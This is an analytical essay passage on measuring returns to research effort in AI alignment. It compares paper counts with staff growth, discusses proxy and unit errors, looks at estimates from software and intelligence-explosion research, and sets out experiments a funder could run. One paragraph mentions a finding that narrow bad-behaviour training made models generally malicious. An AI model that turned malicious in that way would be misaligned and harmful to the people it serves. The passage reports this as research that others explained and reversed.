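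Cotton-Barratt's argument explicitly excludes such cases, and for them he recommends a different model, which he had set out for the Global Priorities Project. There, the unknown is how hard the one problem is. If it could take anything from x to y units of effort, and each order of magnitude in between is equally likely, the chance of having solved it after z units is

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

The chance of success also rises with the logarithm of effort. Suppose, for illustration, that we believed at the outset that alignment would take between 1,000 and 1 million person-years. We would have put the chance of success at 33 per cent within the first 10,000 person-years and 43 per cent within the first 20,000. If the field has now spent 10,000 person-years without success, the chance that the next 10,000 will be enough is about 15 per cent.

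Suppose a problem remains unsolved after 10,000 person-years of work, and the total effort needed is assumed to be distributed evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10,000 and 1 million person-years. Another 10,000 person-years would then have about a 15 per cent chance of solving it, so a funder could have a reason to pay for that work even if the list of solved problems had not changed for a decade. But this estimate depends on the assumed range. If the upper limit were 100,000 person-years, the chance would be about 30 per cent, and a history of unsuccessful attempts would do little to show which limit was right.

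## What the measurement limits do to estimates of returns

The published series allow a ratio estimate for alignment, but a poor one. The three-conference tracker counted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 744 in 2025, a continuously compounded growth rate of ln(744/48)/3, or 0.91 a year. McAleese's count of technical FTEs doubled from 300 to 600 over the same years, which is 0.23 a year. The ratio of paper growth to FTE growth is therefore about 4.

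ETO's broader count of safety articles grew at a continuous rate of 0.28 a year between 2017 and 2022. McAleese's fitted growth rate for technical staff is 21 per cent a year, or 0.19 in continuous terms. Dividing article growth by staff growth gives an estimate of about 1.5 for returns to scale, but other pairings of the same sources give different estimates.

| Output series | Growth | Input series | Growth | Ratio |
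|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker, 2022–2025 | 0.91 | Technical FTEs, 2022 and 2025 | 0.23 | 4.0 |
| Tracker, 2022–2025 | 0.91 | All FTEs, 2022 and 2025 | 0.34 | 2.7 |
| Forum posts and arXiv papers, 2017–2022 | at least 0.60 | Technical FTEs, fitted | 0.19 | at least 3.1 |
| Silva's safety and ethics papers, 2020–2025 | 0.39 | Technical FTEs, fitted | 0.19 | 2.1 |
| ETO, all articles, 2017–2022 | 0.28 | Technical FTEs, fitted | 0.19 | 1.5 |
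| ETO, articles with an American author, 2019–2024 | 0.10 | Technical FTEs, fitted | 0.19 | 0.5 |

If r were 4, doubling the workforce would eventually multiply output by 16, compared with about 1.4 if r were 0.5.

None of these figures is a credible estimate of r. In the lower four rows, the two growth rates cover different years, because McAleese fitted his rate to a series that runs to 2025. That series also has inflated early values. In every row, the headcount leaves out most of the authors. When more people who aren't on McAleese's list start writing about safety, the researchers on it appear to become more productive.

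Papers per year are also a flow, while A in the Jones law is accumulated progress. The two grow at the same rate only when growth is steady, and growth in the tracker's series is far from steady. Its running total rose from 114 papers at the end of 2022 to 1,329 at the end of 2025, which gives a ratio of 3.5 instead of 4. But the tracker starts in 2019, so this total omits earlier papers. If the same conferences had published 100 safety papers before 2019, the ratio would be 2.7.

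### When the proxy grows faster than progress

Better matching of years and authors would not remove the main error, which comes from using a proxy at all. Let M be the proxy, such as the number of papers, and let m be the number of papers per unit of real progress, so that M = A × m. Growth rates of multiplied quantities add up, so M grows at g_A + g_m, and

ratio estimate = (g_A + g_m) / g_I = r + g_m / g_I

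The estimate is too high by g_m/g_I, where g_m is the proxy's growth minus the growth of real output. If the proxy grows more slowly than real output, as a benchmark score does near its ceiling, g_m is negative and the estimate is too low.

Suppose one person thinks new alignment researchers achieve almost nothing (r near 0) and another thinks output keeps pace with the workforce (r = 1). With staff growing at 0.23 a year, the error in the estimate of r is larger than the gap between these views once the proxy outgrows real output by more than 0.23 a year. The tracker's papers grew at 0.91 a year. If r is really 1, the proxy outgrew real output by 0.68 a year (g_m), and the estimate of 4 is too high by 3.

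Nobody can measure the contribution of an average alignment paper accurately enough to tell r = 1 from r = 0.3, which is roughly the value for the American economy. If we treat 2022–2025 as a steady path, the same figures imply that the average paper contributed about 50 per cent less each year than the year before with r = 1, and about 57 per cent less with r = 0.3.

Alignment's workforce is growing fast, which makes estimates of r less sensitive to measurement errors. Research effort in the American economy grew at only 5.15 per cent a year, so an error of one percentage point in productivity growth changes r by 0.19. In alignment, the same error changes r by about 0.04. A fairly crude output measure would therefore be good enough, but the errors in paper counts may be tens of percentage points a year.

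A longer data series reduces the error from a one-time change in measurement. If conferences became twice as willing to accept safety papers at some point between 2022 and 2025, and nothing else changed, that would add 1 to an estimate based on those years. Over twelve years of equally fast hiring, the same change would add only 0.25. A steady drift, such as papers containing less research every year, adds the same amount to the estimate however many years the data cover.

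### The choice of units

Even without drift, two analysts who agreed on how far the field had come could report very different elasticities if one measured the share of alignment done and the other measured the share remaining. Suppose the total effort so far doubles and alignment goes from 10 to 20 per cent done. The share done has an elasticity of 1 with respect to effort, so a 1 per cent increase in effort raises it by 1 per cent. The share remaining falls from 90 to 80 per cent, which gives an elasticity of ln(80/90)/ln 2, or about −0.17, so the same increase in effort reduces it by only about 0.17 per cent.

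The gap changes as the work goes on. The table continues the example on the assumption that progress stays proportional to effort.

| Total effort | Share done | Elasticity over the last doubling | Share remaining | Elasticity over the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | | 90% | |
| 2 | 20% | 1 | 80% | −0.17 |
| 4 | 40% | 1 | 60% | −0.42 |
| 8 | 80% | 1 | 20% | −1.58 |

An analyst would report constant returns using the share of the work done, but sharply rising returns using the share remaining. A funder who thinks the danger is proportional to the unsolved part has reason to prefer the share remaining. Someone who wants to know how fast researchers are progressing would prefer the share done.

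Benchmark scores have the same problem. If staff double while a model's score on an honesty test rises from 90 to 95 per cent, the ratio is 0.08 when output is measured by the score, but 1 when it is measured by the number of answers per failure, which rises from 10 to 20.

A measure that stops at 100 per cent also doesn't fit the Jones law, which has no upper limit. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, deals with physical limits on hardware and software by multiplying the growth rate by

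(log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S_0)

where S is the current level, S_0 the starting level and S_max the ceiling. Applied to a field that starts at 10 per cent done, this factor is 1 at the start, 0.70 at 20 per cent, 0.30 at 50 per cent and less than 0.05 at 90 per cent. Anyone who fitted the ordinary law to such a history would attribute the whole slowdown to ideas getting harder to find, and would underestimate r. Engineers can at least calculate some of the limits on computing from physics. For alignment, the ceiling is 100 per cent by definition, but nobody knows how close the field is to it.

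### Returns in software research

Software research shows how much better an estimate can be when output is measurable. Erdil and colleagues measured progress in the chess engine Stockfish by how much less computing power each version needed to play equally well. They treated a gain of about 99 points in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength, as a doubling of efficiency. They measured input by the number of tests contributors ran each day on the project's shared testing platform. For 2013 to 2024, they had 255 usable observations of output and daily figures for input.

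The estimate of r is 0.825 with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.1. Because the number of tests didn't rise in step with efficiency, the data also allow separate estimates of the two exponents, 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β. Doubling testing would therefore make progress about 31 per cent faster at first and leave the engine about 77 per cent more efficient in the long run.

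Erdil and colleagues also tested whether the input predicts output at all. They fitted the model once with λ free to take any value and once with λ fixed at 0, which would mean that the input has no effect on the speed of progress. The free version always fits at least as well, so they tested whether it fits better by more than chance would explain. For Stockfish, an improvement as large as the one they found would occur about four times in a thousand if testing had no effect (p ≈ 0.004). They then fitted both versions to the first 80 per cent of the data and compared their predictions for the rest. The free version gave the later data about 16 times the probability that the fixed version did. They still call this weak evidence, partly because testing may have increased when progress looked promising.

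The data for the American economy failed the same test. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to resampled data, the standard error of r was 17.4, for an estimate of about 0.25. The standard error fell to 0.056 when they kept only the results with λ above zero, so nearly all of the apparent precision came from assuming that researchers contribute to output.

An alignment series would probably do worse. Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for separating λ from β: if the logarithms of input and output have a correlation of ρ, n observations are worth n × (1 − ρ²). At the correlation of 0.974 in the American data, ten annual observations of alignment would be worth about half of one observation. A sudden cut in funding would help more than several more years of steady growth, because input and output might then stop rising together. A simple check is to replace the headcount with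 an unrelated quantity that has also been rising. If that quantity predicts alignment output equally well, the headcount series provides no evidence about what researchers contribute.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for efficiency growth, and they measured input by the number of authors publishing on the subject. They combined these data with very broad starting assumptions, which gave r a 90 per cent chance of lying between 0.03 and 37.5.

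| Domain | Efficiency doubled every | Median estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that check whether a logical formula can be true) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

The intervals are much narrower than the starting range but still wide. They would be misleading if the Jones law doesn't describe these fields, and one observation can't test whether it does. They also depend on which researchers are counted. For vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only authors who worked on deep learning, a group that grew about eight times as fast as the group working on SAT solvers. A broader count would have grown more slowly and given vision a higher r.

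### Two cautions from September 2026

Economists and AI researchers have lately become very interested in r because it affects what happens if AI systems take over AI research. If r is above 1, and nothing else holds research back, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If r is below 1, progress fades unless people keep adding computing power or other inputs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.7–2.1, 0.4–2.7 and 1.1–3.2, so two of the three include values both above and below 1.

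Chan and colleagues give several reasons why even these intervals may be too narrow. The estimates come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, and some of the gains they attribute to researchers may have been possible only because of that growth, which would make r too high. The estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make r too low. The number of published authors is a poor measure of labour, and using it could make r too high or too low.

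Researchers have also mostly tested the Jones law on fields growing by a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues worry that it may fail at the much higher growth rates of an intelligence explosion, since some problems must be solved in sequence. The number of alignment staff has already been growing by more than 20 per cent a year, well above the rates in most of those tests.

Chan and colleagues calculate that, at the average of these estimates, fully automated AI research would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But r alone doesn't determine how long this takes. Their averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, and halving both leaves r unchanged but, by the same method, lengthens the time from about 17 months to about 32.

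Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a ratio estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and explain that it equals the return to research only on a balanced growth path, where output grows at a constant rate. In their rough calculation, efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so r is 1. They also list other published estimates of efficiency growth, from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year for the whole development process. If research effort still triples each year, those two figures give r values of about 0.4 and 2.1. The choice of output measure can therefore change r more than fivefold, even in a field with several reasonable measures.

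They measure research effort as an average of the growth rates of researchers and computing power, weighted by spending on each. If a third of alignment spending went on computing power, and that computing power grew as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, 3.3-fold a year, research effort would have grown at 0.55 a year instead of 0.23, and the ratio for conference papers would fall from 4 to 1.7.

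The labour of AI agents is even harder to include. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If anything similar is happening in alignment teams, a count of people increasingly understates the input, and any ratio of output to input based on that count will be too high.

Cunningham and colleagues can avoid some of the difficulty with units. They estimate that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises AI capabilities by about 6.5 per cent, on a scale that is the exponential of Epoch's capability index. Dividing the index by ten before taking the exponential would reduce this to 0.65 per cent, but it would also make research effort ten times as sensitive to capabilities. They need only the product of the two sensitivities, which stays the same. The units of alignment progress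 would also cancel if we knew how much progress a researcher adds and how much a unit of progress reduces the danger, but at present we know neither.

### Why the software figures don't carry over

Estimates of r for software vary too widely to provide a single value that could be applied to alignment. Across the four domains in the table, the 90 per cent intervals together run from about 0.25 to 6.9. Doubling a field's workforce would raise its output by 19 per cent at the low end of that range and multiply it by about 119 at the high end.

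The chess estimate is more precise, but it measures the return to tests, not people. Stockfish is also an unusually favourable case because everyone works on the same program, automated test games show whether a change helps, and each contributor builds on the changes already accepted. Alignment researchers often disagree about whether a result is progress, and a good result in one line of work may not help another. The closest parallel is probably the automated research on known failures, where agents share code and a program scores every attempt. Even there, a method that scored well on one benchmark often brought no improvement on the next.

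The value of efficiency research also doesn't depend on a single success. A program that runs 30 per cent faster is useful even if nobody improves it again, but getting 30 per cent of the way to controlling a superhuman AI may be worth very little.

### Whether alignment researchers stack

Nate Soares of MIRI argues that alignment researchers don't "stack", by which he means that a team four times as large would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. He thinks the few people with a promising intuition about alignment each pursue a different direction, and he reports several failed attempts to get people who can lead research to pursue the same one. In a deliberately crude example, he imagines that every such person would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of study on their own path. Adding people would then not produce a solution any sooner.

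Several readers replied that adding researchers can still be worthwhile even if their work doesn't build on each other's. Most directions probably lead nowhere, but nobody knows which until someone has tried them. If each direction independently has a 5 per cent chance of working, ten of them give a 40 per cent chance that at least one will, and 50 give a 92 per cent chance. But if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, trying more of them doesn't help.

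Another reader questioned the fixed 30 years. If the time each person needs is random, with an average of 30 years and the same chance of success every year, the first of n people will finish after 30/n years on average, as fast as if they had stacked perfectly. A third possibility is that every path takes some minimum time. The last column below assumes a minimum of 10 years, followed by a random period that averages 20.

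| People on separate paths | Always 30 years | Random, average 30 | 10 years, then random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| 4 | 30 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 12 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.3 | 10.2 |

The second column is too pessimistic, since some people will surely be luckier or quicker than others. The third is too optimistic, because a hundred people who start today are unlikely to solve alignment in four months. The last seems the most plausible. In it, the first few additional people help a great deal, the last ninety save less than two years, and even a hundred people would miss a deadline eight years away. How many people to fund then depends on the minimum time and on how soon the solution is needed.

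Some readers also doubted that research contributions will always fail to build on one another. Academics usually have to build on earlier work to publish, while forum writers get more attention by inventing their own framework. Leading a group takes different skills from having ideas, so a good theorist should expect to fail at first when trying to organise other theorists. Even abandoned lines of research may help, since a newcomer who reads about them can start closer to the answer.

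Historical examples don't settle the matter. One reader recalled problems that brilliant people had solved by working together, and another responded with large projects that achieved little, including Japan's Fifth Generation computer programme. One reader suggested the more systematic approach of listing important discoveries and working out whether people made each one in parallel or in sequence.

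For alignment itself, the most useful evidence would be a record of each research direction's starting date, the number of people working on it each year, and the dates it reached comparable milestones. If adding researchers to a direction speeds it up, directions with more people should reach their milestones sooner. If it doesn't, but trying more directions helps, team size should make little difference, and having more separate directions should lead to an earlier first success. Promising directions attract people, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the benefit of larger teams. Randomly assigning some newcomers to either an existing team or a direction of their own would give more convincing evidence.

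There is some evidence that research efforts stack on well-defined problems. After a published result showed that training models on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made them malicious in general, several teams built on it and could explain and reverse the effect within about four months. Soares could reasonably reply that an experiment is easy to share when anyone can repeat it, and that he is concerned with work that starts from an intuition the researcher can barely explain.

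The two sides may also have different people in mind. *PSA*, a forum post whose authors work on AI safety but not on alignment, argues that very little research is unarguably a direct attempt to work out how to align superintelligent AI, though it admits that much other work is debatable. If only a few dozen of McAleese's 600 technical researchers do what Soares means by alignment, the growth of the whole group is weak evidence about whether such researchers stack.

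### Estimates that are still possible

Nobody can yet estimate r for the whole field, but narrower estimates could still help a funder. The most reliable would be the return to adding people or agents to one defined task. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, and use AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour.

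An alignment version could measure how long teams of different sizes take to reach a fixed score on a held-out test. This avoids the problem with units because every team starts and finishes at the same levels, whether the analyst measures progress by the score, its logarithm or its square. Erdil and colleagues solve the Jones law for the time between two levels of A, which is proportional to I^(−λ) if the workforce, I, stays constant. If one agent needs 40 hours and four agents need 20, λ is 0.5.

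Such an experiment would be cheap by the standards of AI research. Chen and colleagues reported that an agent cost $4 an hour. At that rate, ten runs at each team size (one, two, four and eight agents), lasting up to 48 hours each, would cost at most $29,000 in model use, plus hardware. If the times for teams of the same size typically differed by a factor of about 1.6, the standard error of λ would be about 0.1. A funder would learn whether to put eight researchers on one problem or two on each of four problems, at least for problems of that kind.

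The result would be less informative about the whole field, because unscored work would still limit how fast alignment could progress.

Where an experiment is too expensive, Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and twice both. If managers answered 1.4 times, 1.3 times and 2 times, the last figure would exceed the product of the first two, 1.82. That would suggest that increasing researchers and computing power together adds more than the separate gains would predict, and that a funder who pays only for salaries will get less progress than expected. Managers may exaggerate the value of a larger team, so comparing the three answers is safer than relying on any single answer.

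Comparing similar teams or grants would show what the next grant buys. A funder with more good applications than money could draw lots among those close to the cut-off. Two years later, assessors who don't know which applicants won could judge what all of them had produced. The funder could also give some winners enough for two researchers and others enough for four. These comparisons are close to the decision funders face, because they concern the people funders could still add.

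A comparison of grant winners and losers would need to be large. With 40 of each, a funder could reliably detect only a difference of more than about 0.6 standard deviations, which is a big difference because the quality of research varies a great deal. Some losers would find money elsewhere, which would make the grants look less useful than they were. Some winners would hire people away from other alignment teams, and the comparison would count those people's work as new output even though it had only moved between teams. The results also wouldn't show what would happen if the field became ten times as large.

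The best available way to decide on the total number of researchers is to calculate returns from several measures and see whether the decision changes. Adding 100 people to a field of 600 would eventually raise output by 5 per cent if r is 0.3, by 17 per cent if r is 1, and by 26 per cent if r is 1.5. A funder who would pay for a 3 per cent gain can go ahead in all three cases, while one who needs 10 per cent has to decide which value of r to believe. The range of r should extend close to zero unless someone has shown that the input predicts the output. Agreement between measures offers limited reassurance, because the recent boom in AI has inflated most of them at once.

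Lists of open problems could help if outsiders score them and someone records how many people work on each problem. A funder could then see whether problems with four researchers get solved more often than those with two. One list would seldom be enough, because even with 100 problems split equally between the two groups, solution rates of 30 and 44 per cent would be only weak evidence of a difference. Several lists scored in the same way might show which kinds of problem tend to get solved when more people work on them and which stay unsolved regardless. A funder could then decide how many researchers to support on each kind without a single estimate for the whole field.
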